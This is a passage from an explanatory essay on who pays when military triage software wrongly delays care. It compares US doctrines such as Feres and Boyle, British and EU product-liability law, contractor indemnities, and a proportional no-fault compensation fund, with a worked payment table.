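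*Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, calls the new standard vague. It advises contractors to gather evidence that the government approved the way they carry out military policies. For triage software, gathering such evidence could help patients as well as companies, because someone in the army would have to read about a questionable feature before approving it.

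Even if a company loses the shield, the family must still prove its case under state law, and American courts disagree about whether software is a "product". If it isn't, the family generally has to prove negligence. FDA clearance through the 510(k) route, which APPRAISE-HRI took, usually doesn't block such claims, though full FDA approval often does. A company that has to compensate a soldier generally cannot make the government share the cost, because the Supreme Court extended *Feres* to that kind of claim in 1977.

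### When the army makes the software

These rules leave a gap when the army is the manufacturer, as it was when it applied for clearance of APPRAISE-HRI. If a flaw in such an app killed D, *Feres* would bar a suit against the government, and the malpractice system covers neither product liability nor care in the field. *Hencely* would not help, because there would be no company to sue. B and C would still face the foreign-country exclusion. An army can therefore remove a family's best chance of damages by writing its own software, even if the code is identical to that of a commercial product.

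If the Army licensed its app to a company, the family would have someone to sue, but the company could argue that it had copied the government's design exactly. *Boyle* would then probably protect it against claims about the original algorithm, though not against claims about faults it had added. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Boyle* that it made little sense to protect the government's design choices only when the government built the equipment itself.

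### Britain and the European Union

British soldiers have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence since 1987. The doctrine of combat immunity still bars claims over decisions in battle, but in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) the UK Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly and let claims about equipment and training proceed. A soldier's family would therefore have a better chance with a claim that the ministry failed to test the software than with one about a medic's choice under fire. The Armed Forces Compensation Scheme also pays for injuries and deaths caused by service, and claimants do not have to prove fault.

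Foreigners have a better chance in British courts than in American ones. In 2017 the High Court awarded damages to four Iraqis whom British forces had unlawfully detained and, in some cases, mistreated. Human rights law can apply to prisoners in British custody abroad, which would help B. But the doctrine of Crown act of state can bar ordinary negligence claims over acts of government policy in foreign military operations.

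Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective goods without proof of negligence, but it is unclear whether this covers software supplied on its own. The Law Commission is reviewing the law. British law has no established equivalent of the *Boyle* defence, so a company that followed the ministry's specifications would have to rely on more general arguments.

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products supplied after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, claimants must show a defect, harm and a causal link, but they need not prove negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if a company refuses.

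Unlike the EU's AI Act, the directive has no general exclusion for military products. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and probably would not cover software that an army wrote for its own use. A company remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to provide necessary safety updates. It can defend itself by showing that mandatory legal requirements caused the defect, but generally not by showing that it followed a customer's specifications. A European supplier could therefore be liable for a weight that the army specified, even though an American one might be shielded. If the death happened outside the EU, the court would first have to decide which country's law applied.

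### Insurance, indemnities and no-fault payments

Insurance would enable a small software company to pay a judgment, although many policies exclude war. The army would probably bear the cost through higher prices, as the court predicted in *Boyle*. If a company can't get enough insurance, Miller & Chevalier suggest asking for an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, which lets the government cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous risks. It is uncertain whether triage software would qualify.

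Both arrangements protect the company first, and the family still has to win or settle a lawsuit before it gets anything. An unlimited indemnity would also reduce the company's reason to look for flaws. A better one would cover only features that the company had tested and disclosed, so the company would still pay for hidden flaws and unapproved updates.

A no-fault fund would pay families directly. The United States already does this for some vaccine injuries, using a tax on each dose. For triage, the hardest question would be whether the delay caused the death, as in a criminal trial. The table compares two ways to pay for 100 wrongly delayed casualties of each kind, at $100,000 for each death that the delay caused. It again assumes that prompt surgery itself kills nobody.

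| Chance of survival, prompt and delayed | Deaths after delay | Deaths caused by delay | Total if the fund pays in full when delay was the likelier cause | Total if each payment matches the chance that delay was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 0.80 and 0.30 | 70 | 50 | $7.0 million | $5.0 million |
| C: 0.75 and 0.40 | 60 | 35 | $6.0 million | $3.5 million |
| D: 0.90 and 0.60 | 40 | 30 | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |
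| A graver wound: 0.30 and 0.10 | 90 | 20 | $0 | $2.0 million |

If families are paid in full whenever delay was the more likely cause of death, the total paid is too high in the first three cases and zero in the last, where delay killed 20 people. Payments proportional to the chance that delay caused the death match the total harm in every case. Each family in the last row would get about $22,000, because that chance is 22 per cent. The Pentagon's malpractice regulations already use a similar idea, reducing damages to match the chance of a better outcome that the patient lost.

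The main objection to a fund is that it could make errors a routine expense. The army could reduce this risk by investigating every paid claim, publishing the causes and charging the cost to the command that approved the software. The fund could also recover its payments from any company that had hidden a flaw or installed an unapproved update. The fund would have the logs and experts needed to bring that case, which B's family almost certainly would not have.

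Paying an enemy soldier's family would be politically difficult, and Article 12 does not require equal payments because it covers the order of treatment, not compensation. But a fund only for the army's own soldiers would mostly help families who already receive benefits. If money were limited, it would do more good for prisoners and local civilians, who otherwise usually get little or nothing.
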